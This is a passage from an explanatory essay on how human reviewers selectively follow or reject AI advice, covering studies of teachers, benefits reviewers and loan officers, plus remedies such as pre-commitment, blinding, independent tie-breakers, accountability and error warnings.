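If reviewers without advice deny 20% of valid claims and 80% of invalid ones, only "deny" advice changes their decisions, which would be a pure case of selective adherence. If they instead deny 34% of valid claims and 89% of invalid ones without advice, "pay" and "deny" advice move them equally far in opposite directions, and the office's problem is a general bias against claimants.

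Even a pure case wouldn't prove a motive, because reviewers may have reason to trust one kind of advice more. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best threshold is

c = natural logarithm of the odds that the advice is correct ÷ d′

By this formula, the reviewers' thresholds would be ideal if half of the "pay" advice and about a fifth of the "deny" advice were wrong. In the audit, half of each was wrong, but the reviewers didn't know that. If the AI had recommended too many payments in their ordinary work, they were right to be warier of "pay". *Beyond AI advice* (2026) makes a related point with its own model, in which how readily a person should take advice depends on how accurate the person and the AI are.

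The auditor can compare the reviewers' thresholds with the AI's past record, or tell the reviewers how often each kind of advice is wrong. If they know the error rates are equal and still treat the two kinds differently, the difference is harder to defend. But they might not believe the figures, as some of the Danish doctors may not have.

### Teachers correcting harsh and lenient grades

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a student's answers to one exercise, a list of which answers were correct, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The grade was deliberately too low for some teachers and too high for others. In the harsh version, four of the five answers were correct, so the work deserved an 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so it deserved a 2. The researchers told each teacher that the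 grade came from either a colleague or an AI, chosen at random, and then asked what grade the teacher would give.

| Average distance from the fair grade | Grade from a colleague | Grade from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested grade too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Suggested grade too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the grade was too harsh, teachers ended up further from the fair grade if they thought it came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues report that the gap was 22% larger, or 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), after accounting for differences between the teachers. Without that adjustment, the difference was 0.20 points, or about 14%. When the grade was too lenient, the source made no significant difference, but the interval was wide, from 0.63 points closer to the fair grade with the AI to 0.41 points further away.

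The study found that calling the grader an AI made harsh errors more persistent, not that teachers were worse at correcting harsh errors than lenient ones. Teachers who saw the AI's lenient grade ended up further from the fair grade (1.81 points) than those who saw its harsh one (1.58). This comparison is difficult to interpret, however, because the student's work differed and some teachers may be reluctant to give anybody a 2.

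The experiment is also only indirect evidence about selective adherence, because harsh grades do not suit every teacher. The effect of the AI label did not vary significantly with how leniently each teacher usually graded. If teachers had been accepting the AI's grades when these suited their own standards, strict teachers should have been the most willing to accept a harsh one. No teacher saw a correct suggested grade, so the experiment cannot provide a false-alarm rate or separate sensitivity from threshold.

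Goulas and colleagues argue that teachers let harsh grades stand because they thought the AI was competent. Their evidence is confusing because this explanation requires teachers to have rated the AI as more able than a human grader in the harsh version, but the paper also reports that they rated human graders as more able in both versions. The teachers gave these ratings after grading, so they may have been justifying what they had just done.

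### Randomising the stake

People's wishes and beliefs tend to go together, so researchers who want to isolate a motive need to change what people want. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue that, for reasons like this, standard study designs often can't support conclusions about motives. Merola writes in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that scholars now mostly agree that a successful test has to manipulate the motive experimentally.

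The auditor at the benefits office could do this by randomly assigning half the reviewers a bonus for each claim they deny and the other half a bonus for each claim they approve. Both groups would see the same closed claims with the same advice. Because chance decides who gets which bonus, the two groups should, on average, have the same beliefs about claimants and the AI.

If beliefs explain the original gap, both groups will still catch about 80% of the wrong "pay" advice and 50% of the wrong "deny" advice. If the stake explains it, the pattern will reverse in the group that earns more by paying claims. A smaller change would suggest that both matter. The auditor would again need some reviewers in each group to work without advice, because a bonus for denials will increase denials even among reviewers who get no advice.

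Few experiments on AI advice vary the stake in this way, although Chan's study of loan officers came close. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers on how online workers make decisions with AI. Of the 88 that described the pay, 41 mentioned a basic payment but no bonus. Even a bonus for accuracy doesn't give people a reason to prefer a particular answer, because it rewards whichever answer is correct.

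A real agency could randomly vary a milder stake than paying caseworkers to deny people benefits, which it could hardly do. For example, it could vary whether the reviewer or a colleague has to do the extra work that one of the answers creates. The test would show how much that stake matters on average, but not which reviewers it influenced.

Researchers can also vary when people learn about their stake. In *Bribing the Self*, Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020) studied advisers who earned a commission for recommending a particular investment. Some learned about the commission before they judged the investments, and others only afterwards. Both groups had the same financial incentive, but the advisers who knew about it in advance could also let it affect their judgement of which investment was better, and they recommended the one that paid a commission more often.

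Greed alone can't explain that difference, because the commission was the same. Giving self-serving advice seems to be easier if you can first persuade yourself that it is good. The same design would work with AI. Researchers could tell half the reviewers about a bonus before they read the AI's recommendation, and tell the rest after they had rated how convincing it was.

### Messages that should teach a rational person nothing

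In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2024) separated motives from beliefs differently. He kept people's existing motives but gave them messages that a rational person would have no reason to trust or distrust.

One question in the experiment asked for the American murder rate in 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Participants gave the median of their beliefs, a guess they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then read a message saying that the true answer was higher, or lower, than their guess. The message came from either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong. Participants didn't know which, and had to estimate the chance that it was True News.

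Suppose a participant guesses 50 murders per million people and considers the true answer equally likely to be higher or lower. True News sends the message "higher" when the answer is higher, and Fake News sends it when the answer is lower, so by her own account each source has a 50% chance of sending it. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the message shouldn't change her opinion of the source. That holds whether she thinks the murder rate is very high or very low, because the message compares the answer with her own guess.

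A motivated reasoner will trust a message more if he likes what it says. A Republican might want the murder rate under Obama to be higher than he guessed, while a Democrat might want it lower. Across nine political topics, participants thought that messages favouring their party were about 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages against it. The difference was larger among stronger partisans, and it appeared in eight of the nine topics when each was considered separately. Trust in messages about neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell between trust in favourable and unfavourable political messages. A replication a year later confirmed the results.

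Participants also trusted Fake News about 6 points more than True News on the political questions. Their guesses tended to be wrong in the direction their party would like, so a true message would often point away from the party's preferred answer and a false one further toward it.

The design depends on people reporting their medians accurately. Suppose people who want a high answer guess slightly too low, so that they think there is a 55% chance the answer is higher than their guess. They should then rate the message "higher" as 55% likely to be true and "lower" as 45% likely. That 10-point gap is about as large as the one in the experiment, so a small error of this kind could account for the whole result.

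Thaler recognised that people might make a hasty guess and then think harder when the message appears, which could bring them closer to what their party believes. He found no sign that they thought longer about messages they liked, since they spent an average of 14.6 seconds on those and 14.8 seconds on the others. This is only weak evidence, because people can think differently in the same amount of time. The similar times also mean that an auditor who looked only at reading times would have missed the difference in trust. Simpler misunderstandings are less of a problem. For example, if participants thought that Fake News sent messages at random, a rational person would still learn nothing about the source.

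The method would suit reviewers who estimate numbers, such as pathologists judging the percentage of tumour cells in a sample. Researchers could ask for an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low, then show a message from an AI that is either always right or always wrong. They could also randomly pay half the pathologists more for high answers, which would avoid having to infer motives from politics. If the pathologists trusted the AI more when its message favoured the better-paid answer, their wishes would be the likely reason. But real AI advice contains information about the case, so the researchers would still need seeded errors to measure how many wrong decisions this misplaced trust causes.

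## What reduces selective adherence

An audit can detect selective adherence but doesn't reduce it. To reduce it, an organisation can act before reviewers see the AI's advice, change how they receive it, or change what happens to them afterwards. Researchers have rarely tested these remedies on selective adherence. Most of the evidence comes from studies of automation bias or of discrimination in decisions made without AI, and a remedy for automation bias could make selective adherence worse.

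### Committing to criteria in advance

People who commit to their criteria in advance can't easily change them to suit a candidate. In Uhlmann and Cohen's research on choosing a police chief, this commitment removed discrimination.

Before opening any risk scores, a child welfare team could write down which facts justify setting one aside, such as reliance on records more than five years old. If the team then used that rule to discount a high score for a family it hoped to screen out, it would also have to discount a score based on equally old records for a family it wanted to investigate. The team should write one list for all its cases, because a worker who has already read a file can choose criteria that lead to the answer she prefers.

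No list of reasons will cover every case. The Allegheny worker noticed that a score counted a father who was in jail, which was a good reason to reject it but not one that anybody would have thought to write down. The team could allow such exceptions but count how many reject high scores and how many reject low ones. Vague criteria are a bigger problem, since a reviewer can stretch "relevant history" to fit almost any case.

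Chatbot users can commit in advance to a question, a number of attempts and a rule for combining the answers. Researchers who label text with AI can choose the model and prompt before they test their hypothesis. This stops them from picking the result they like, but the model may still mislead them, as it often did in the study by Baumann and colleagues.

### Hiding information that triggers a bias

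A reviewer can't apply a stereotype to someone whose group she doesn't know. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* (Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva, 2023) gives the example of orchestras that hired more women after musicians began to audition behind a screen. An organisation can also hide a fact at one step and reveal it at another. American courts usually keep a defendant's criminal record from the people deciding whether he is guilty, but consider it when sentencing him. Similarly, a school board could choose which teacher to let go without seeing any surnames, and learn them only when it writes the letters.

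Blinding fails if reviewers can guess the hidden information. A postal code, for instance, may reveal a person's ethnicity. American employers apparently tried to guess applicants' criminal records when they could not see them.

Blinding can also harm the people it is supposed to protect. Hertwig and colleagues cite research showing that women reoffend less than men with similar records, so a risk score that ignores gender overestimates women's risk. A judge who didn't know a defendant's gender couldn't correct the overestimate. Blinding is therefore safest for facts that have no legitimate bearing on the decision, such as a teacher's surname. It does little to counter a first impression that comes from the evidence itself.

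### Letting the person and the AI judge separately

An organisation can also hide the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* compares the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the advice and then decides, with a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person and an AI judge the same case separately.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

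The result is the same as a majority vote among two people and an AI, but the second person works only on disputed cases.

The researchers used ten existing datasets to work out what would have happened if they had paired people's unaided answers in this way, rather than running the procedure live. The datasets contained more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting rearrests. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The overall estimate was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27).

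Most of the improvement came from cases where the AI was right and the first person was wrong. In these cases, people who received AI advice usually kept their own answer, while a second person who had never committed to an answer often reached the same one as the AI.

| Disagreements in every 100 cases | Correct decisions by people with AI advice | Correct decisions with the tree |
|---|---|---|
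| AI right (21 cases) | 7 | 15 |
| AI wrong (13 cases) | 10 | 6 |

The drawback, shown in the second row, is that the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong, because the cases that misled the AI tended to mislead people too. Across all cases where the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice. The tree still did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

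In 11 of 16 comparisons, the tree also beat AI advice that came with an explanation. It did worse in three, all from a study of fake hotel reviews. People working alone in that study were right only 51% of the time, so a tie-breaker was close to guessing and couldn't add much.

If everyone's mistakes are independent, people are right with probability *h* and the AI is right with probability *m*, then

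accuracy of the tree = *hm* + *h*²(1 − *m*) + *h*(1 − *h*)*m*

The first term covers cases in which the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers those in which both people are right and the AI is wrong, and the third those in which the second person sides with a correct AI. It follows that the tree beats the AI alone only if

(*h* ÷ (1 − *h*))² > *m* ÷ (1 − *m*)

For example, people who are right 75% of the time improve the results of an AI that is less than 90% accurate but worsen those of a more accurate one. An organisation would therefore need to reconsider the procedure as its AI improved.

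The main drawback is that the tree required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task, so a thousand cases would take between 1,220 and 1,490 human judgements. The tree therefore used more human labour than the usual arrangement it was compared with, which accounts for some of its advantage. The researchers suggest using senior staff as tie-breakers, since they would see only the disputed cases. Among the least accurate third of people, the tree did 17 points better than AI advice when the tie-breaker came from the most accurate third, but 1 point worse when the tie-breaker was as weak as they were.

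The tree keeps the first reviewer from seeing the advice, so she can't accept or reject it to suit herself. Her own judgement may still be biased, and the tree doesn't correct that when the AI agrees with her. In the earlier example of an invented company with 1,000 job applications, the AI agreed with the selective reviewer's first impression in 600 cases and was wrong in 60 of them. The tree would let all 60 errors through, while the selective reviewer caught 6. The other 400 cases would go to a second person. If she got 80% of them right, she would add 80 mistakes, for a total of 140. That is fewer than the selective reviewer's 166 but more than the 100 the AI would make alone.

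The 60 errors matter most when the reviewer and the AI share a prejudice. If both mark down applicants with foreign surnames, they will agree to reject them, and nobody will check those decisions. The company could also send the second person a random tenth of the agreements. She would then see about 6 of the 60 errors, which wouldn't fix the problem but would be enough to reveal it over several months.

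### Showing evidence without a recommendation

The AI can also help reviewers examine the evidence without recommending an answer. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people saw 16 words and judged whether a particular theme connected some of them. Some participants got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Others got no recommendation but could use the AI to explore the evidence and its uncertainty, which the researchers call hypothesis-driven support. The table shows how each kind of help changed the amount of evidence people needed before they reported a theme, compared with having no AI.

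| Help from the AI | Change in threshold (*c*) |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools to explore alternatives | −0.21 |
| Exploration without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

Tools for exploring alternatives did not stop recommendations from lowering the threshold. Knowledge of the task made people better at spotting themes but did not change their threshold, so expertise may not protect reviewers either.

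Benk and Miller call the change a "hidden bias", but it may not have done any harm. People without AI were very reluctant to report a theme (their threshold was about 1.16), so people who saw recommendations were closer to neutral, with no clear effect on accuracy. The difference between −0.09 and −0.19 is small compared with the uncertainty in each figure, so the advantage of leaving out the recommendation could be due to chance.

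The experiment did not compare welcome and unwelcome advice. In principle, a reviewer can't adhere selectively if the AI doesn't recommend anything, but she can still choose which evidence to explore, as Chan's loan officers did when they left inconvenient explanations unopened. To prevent this, a system would have to show her the evidence for and against her view whether or not she asked for it. Even that may not be enough, since explanations had no clear effect on how much police officers trusted advice that contradicted their own views.

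### Accountability known in advance

Managers often respond to poor decisions by holding staff accountable for them. Accountability can reduce bias, have no effect on it or make it worse, and Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on when each happens in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*. Hall (2015) cites one study that linked accountability to more age stereotyping and another that linked it to flawed performance evaluations.

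In an interview with Government Executive (2017), the psychologist Philip Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Accountability helps, he said, only when people know before they decide that they will have to answer for the decision, respect the audience but do not know its views, and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. Tetlock's research suggests that this works because people who can't tell what their audience wants to hear, and who learn that they are accountable before they see the evidence, often look for the weaknesses in their own reasoning first.

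People who know what their audience wants can provide it. In *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising professionals, accountability sometimes led people to emphasise information acceptable to those they answered to, even if other information was more accurate. A benefits officer who knows their manager wants fewer payments would have a reason to accept every recommendation to deny a claim.

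An agency could apply Tetlock's conditions by telling reviewers at the start that someone from outside their office will ask about a random sample of their decisions on AI advice. The sample should include recommendations the reviewers accepted. Otherwise, like Allegheny's supervisors, they would have no reason to question a high score they agreed with.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc planned to test whether accountability reduces selective adherence. Their conference abstract, *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, describes repeating their experiment on choosing which teacher to let go, with a random half of participants told in advance that they would be accountable. The abstract gives no results, and the two researchers do not appear to have published any. Such a test would need thousands of participants, because it would compare how much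 the teacher's surname affects adherence with and without accountability. Researchers would also have to check that accountable participants weren't favouring the Moroccan-Dutch teacher just to avoid looking prejudiced.

The nearest published evidence comes from accounting. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) asked 410 people to imagine owning a house and estimate its value. Some needed the estimate to decide whether to sell (an operating decision), while others needed it for a loan application (a reporting decision), where a loan officer would presumably check it. Everyone then saw a lower estimate from either an algorithm or an estate agent and could revise their own. Some also read that the adviser was accurate 90% of the time.

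| How far people moved towards the algorithm's estimate | Deciding whether to sell | Applying for a loan |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy not stated | 53% | 72% |
| Told that it was 90% accurate | 65% | 70% |

When people didn't know how accurate the algorithm was, those who expected someone to check their figure relied on it more. Learning the algorithm's accuracy increased reliance on it only among people deciding whether to sell. Learning the estate agent's accuracy raised reliance on the agent's advice for the loan application from 58% to 79%. Aghazadeh and colleagues think that accountable people pay more attention to the 10% of cases an algorithm gets wrong. In a follow-up experiment, people told to aim for objectivity preferred the algorithm to the human more strongly than people told to aim for accuracy did. Accountable reviewers may therefore follow an algorithm partly because it looks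 objective, which would make their decisions easier to defend but not necessarily better.

The difference in accountability was small. On a seven-point scale, loan applicants rated their concern about justifying their use of the advice at 3.82, compared with 3.44 for people deciding whether to sell. The advice was also always 6% below the person's own estimate, so the experiment can't show whether accountability makes people more even-handed. A borrower might dislike a low valuation because it could reduce her loan, or welcome it because nobody would accuse her of exaggerating. To find out, researchers would need to give some people advice higher than their own estimate.

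### Separating the reviewer from those who gain

The most direct way to reduce selective adherence is to remove the reviewer's stake in the outcome. In Chan's experiment, loan officers were less likely to avoid uncomfortable explanations when their pay didn't depend on repayment. In Gneezy and colleagues' experiment, advisers were less self-serving when they learned about their commission late. Both experiments suggest that reviewers should judge a case before they have any reason to want a particular answer.

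In an ordinary office, staff know which answer their employer prefers, so paying them a fixed salary may not be enough to prevent selective adherence. Aghazadeh and colleagues cite a study of auditors in which junior staff who knew their supervisor's view tended to produce evidence that supported it. An insurer that wanted independent reviews of its AI's denials would therefore have to drop bonuses for denying claims, and also either stop managers who benefit from denials from assessing the reviewers or give the reviews to an outside body.

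The same managers shouldn't control the AI, because they could rewrite it to give the answers they want, as ICE did. If a separate body had to approve such changes, it could ask for evidence that the new scores predicted risk better.

Independent reviewers usually know less about each case, so they may miss the private information that justifies an override. They may also choose whichever answer is less work, since they have little else at stake. An organisation can reduce that temptation by asking for the same explanation whether a reviewer accepts or rejects the advice. It could also reward reviewers for catching errors planted in the advice, provided it plants errors in both directions and penalises reviewers for rejecting correct advice.

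### Warnings that may become excuses

A common way to reduce automation bias is to remind people that the AI makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested such reminders in three experiments. In the first, 175 students classified tissue samples for an imaginary disease with help from an AI that was always wrong about one type of sample. Some students read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. As the task went on, the students who read nothing followed its wrong advice more often, while those who read that 20% were wrong remained cautious.

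Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising errors works better than emphasising accuracy, but their first experiment only weakly supports this because the two informed groups did not differ significantly. A general warning also helped in the second experiment. But in the third, people who got a warning and AI advice still made more errors than people who worked alone.

The researchers invented the disease so that participants' earlier beliefs would not affect the results. That made sense for studying automation bias, but it means the experiments can't show how a warning affects someone who already favours an answer. Such a person might recall the warning only when the AI disagrees with her. It would then give her a respectable reason to override unwelcome advice, without making her more likely to check the advice she liked.

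Suppose the selective reviewer in the example of 1,000 applications gets a warning. He now catches 95% of the errors in uncongenial advice instead of 90%, but rejects 40% of the correct uncongenial recommendations instead of 30%. He treats congenial advice as before. He catches 2 more errors but wrongly rejects 36 more correct recommendations, so his wrong decisions rise from 166 to 200. Because his override rate also rises, from 15% to about 19%, a manager worried about automation bias would think the warning had worked.

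One experiment found that warnings can make people reject the wrong advice. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that risk scores used in sentencing must come with warnings about their limitations. *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested those warnings by asking 878 American lay people with jury experience to decide whether to grant bail in past cases with known outcomes, drawn from a set of 50. The warnings changed participants' estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend, and their confidence, but not their decisions. Using simpler wording or telling participants how inaccurate the predictions were made no difference.

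Only the combination of strong graphical warnings, feedback and payment for correct answers made participants follow the advice less. But the reduction was larger when the advice was closer to the truth, so the warnings discouraged people from using the advice that would have helped them most.

This would happen if people used the warnings as an excuse to keep their own opinion, since good advice is most useful to someone whose opinion is wrong. But there are other possible explanations, and the researchers' summary does not compare advice that participants agreed with to advice they didn't. No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether warnings make people more selective. Engel and Grgić-Hlača may already have the data to test this, because in some versions of their experiment participants made a decision before they saw the AI's prediction.
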